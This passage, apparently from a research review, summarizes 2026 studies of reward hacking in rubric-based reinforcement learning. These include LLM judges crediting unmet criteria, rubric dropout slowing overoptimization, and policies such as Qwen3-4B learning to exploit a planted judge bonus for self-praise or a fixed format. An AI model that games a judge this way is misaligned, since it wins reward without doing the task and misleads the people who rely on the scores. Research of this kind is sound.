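Much of the other evidence concerns the judge. Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of criteria newly marked as satisfied by the training judge that all three panel models rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent on medical questions during training. It rose similarly for larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, it stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. The better judge removed most of this problem but didn't prevent the reversal described above.

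Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested whether an answer has to meet a criterion to earn credit for it. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit on a criterion, deleted everything that met it, and left the general remarks. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0 per cent of the edited answers, and GPT-5.4-mini credited 69.8 per cent. One rubric required the model to ask where a heart patient lived. The answer only remarked that guidelines vary by region, and the judge gave it full credit.

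The method gives each criterion three scores, for whether the answer satisfies it, contains the required content and supports it with evidence. It keeps the lowest of the three, but the reward still adds these scores across criteria. The full method, which also revises the rubric during training, beat standard GRPO by 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points on PubMedQA, a set of biomedical questions with known answers. Most of that gain may have little to do with the rubric, because Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO, came within 2 points of the full method on all three models. Each result comes from a single run.

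In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) remove a random 30 to 50 per cent of the criteria at each training step, using the same selection for every answer to a question. GPT-4o-mini scored the answers during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the policy on other benchmarks every 20 steps. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter policy's score from Claude on difficult HealthBench questions peaked at 31.2 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers kept rising. Late in training, Claude's average score on these questions was 28.2 without dropout and 30.1 with half the criteria removed. On science questions, the average rose from 50.4 without dropout to 57.4 with it. Dropout hardly changed the peak on the medical questions, so its main effect there was to slow the later decline.

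Dropout helps without changing the criteria's relative contributions to the expected reward. If each criterion is dropped with probability f, every expected contribution shrinks by the same factor, 1 − f. But dropout also adds noise, and adds more when a lead depends on a single criterion. Suppose one answer leads by 6 points on one criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of six criteria. With f = 0.5, both expected leads are 3 points, but the standard deviation is 3 for the first and 1.22 for the second. Yang and colleagues suggest that this noise slows the learning of tricks that depend on one criterion, but they offer this as an intuition, not an established cause.

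The improvement is therefore evidence that policies overfit a fixed rubric and its judge, but not that trading one criterion off against another is the problem. Yang and colleagues also tried a method that gives more weight to the criteria on which answers differ most. It averaged 27.0 on the medical questions, slightly worse than leaving the weights unchanged.

In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) added a bonus of 0.5 to an ordinary judge's score whenever an answer contained a chosen feature, such as particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a fixed format. Because they had added this flaw themselves, they knew what the policy was exploiting. Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight experiments. The model scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training, 47.4 after training without a bonus,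 and 36.1 after training with a bonus for self-praise.

The planted bonus imitates a biased judge, but in the reward it works like one more easy criterion with a fixed weight. The policy exploited the bonus faster when the rewarded feature was easier to produce. When asked directly, the untrained model praised itself in 95 per cent of attempts but followed the required format in only 66 per cent, and the format spread much more slowly than self-praise after the policy had discovered it. The share of high-scoring answers that used the format took about 140 steps to rise from 20 to 30 per cent, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0.
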